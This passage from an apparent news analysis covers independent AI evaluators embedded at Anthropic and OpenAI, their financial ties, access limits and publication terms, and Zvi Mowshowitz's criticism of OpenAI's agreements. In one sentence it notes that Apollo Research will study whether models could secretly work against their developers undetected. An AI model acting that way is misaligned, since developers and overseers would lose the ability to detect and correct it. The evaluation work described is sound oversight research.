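Financial ties create a similar problem. Anthropic chose Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic is paying for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, evaluators argue that they shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. California's independence rules may not apply, because they cover only audits of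 compliance with state law.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of the company's own alignment tests, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

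Apollo's publication terms are more generous in some respects. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. If employees tell Apollo something it can't establish independently, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

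Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall well short of the September pledge. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal chat system, they can speak to only some of its staff, and none has the job of checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the agreements a retreat. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. The next phase will be a better test of the pledge, particularly if assessors who wrote a harsh report in the first phase want to return.
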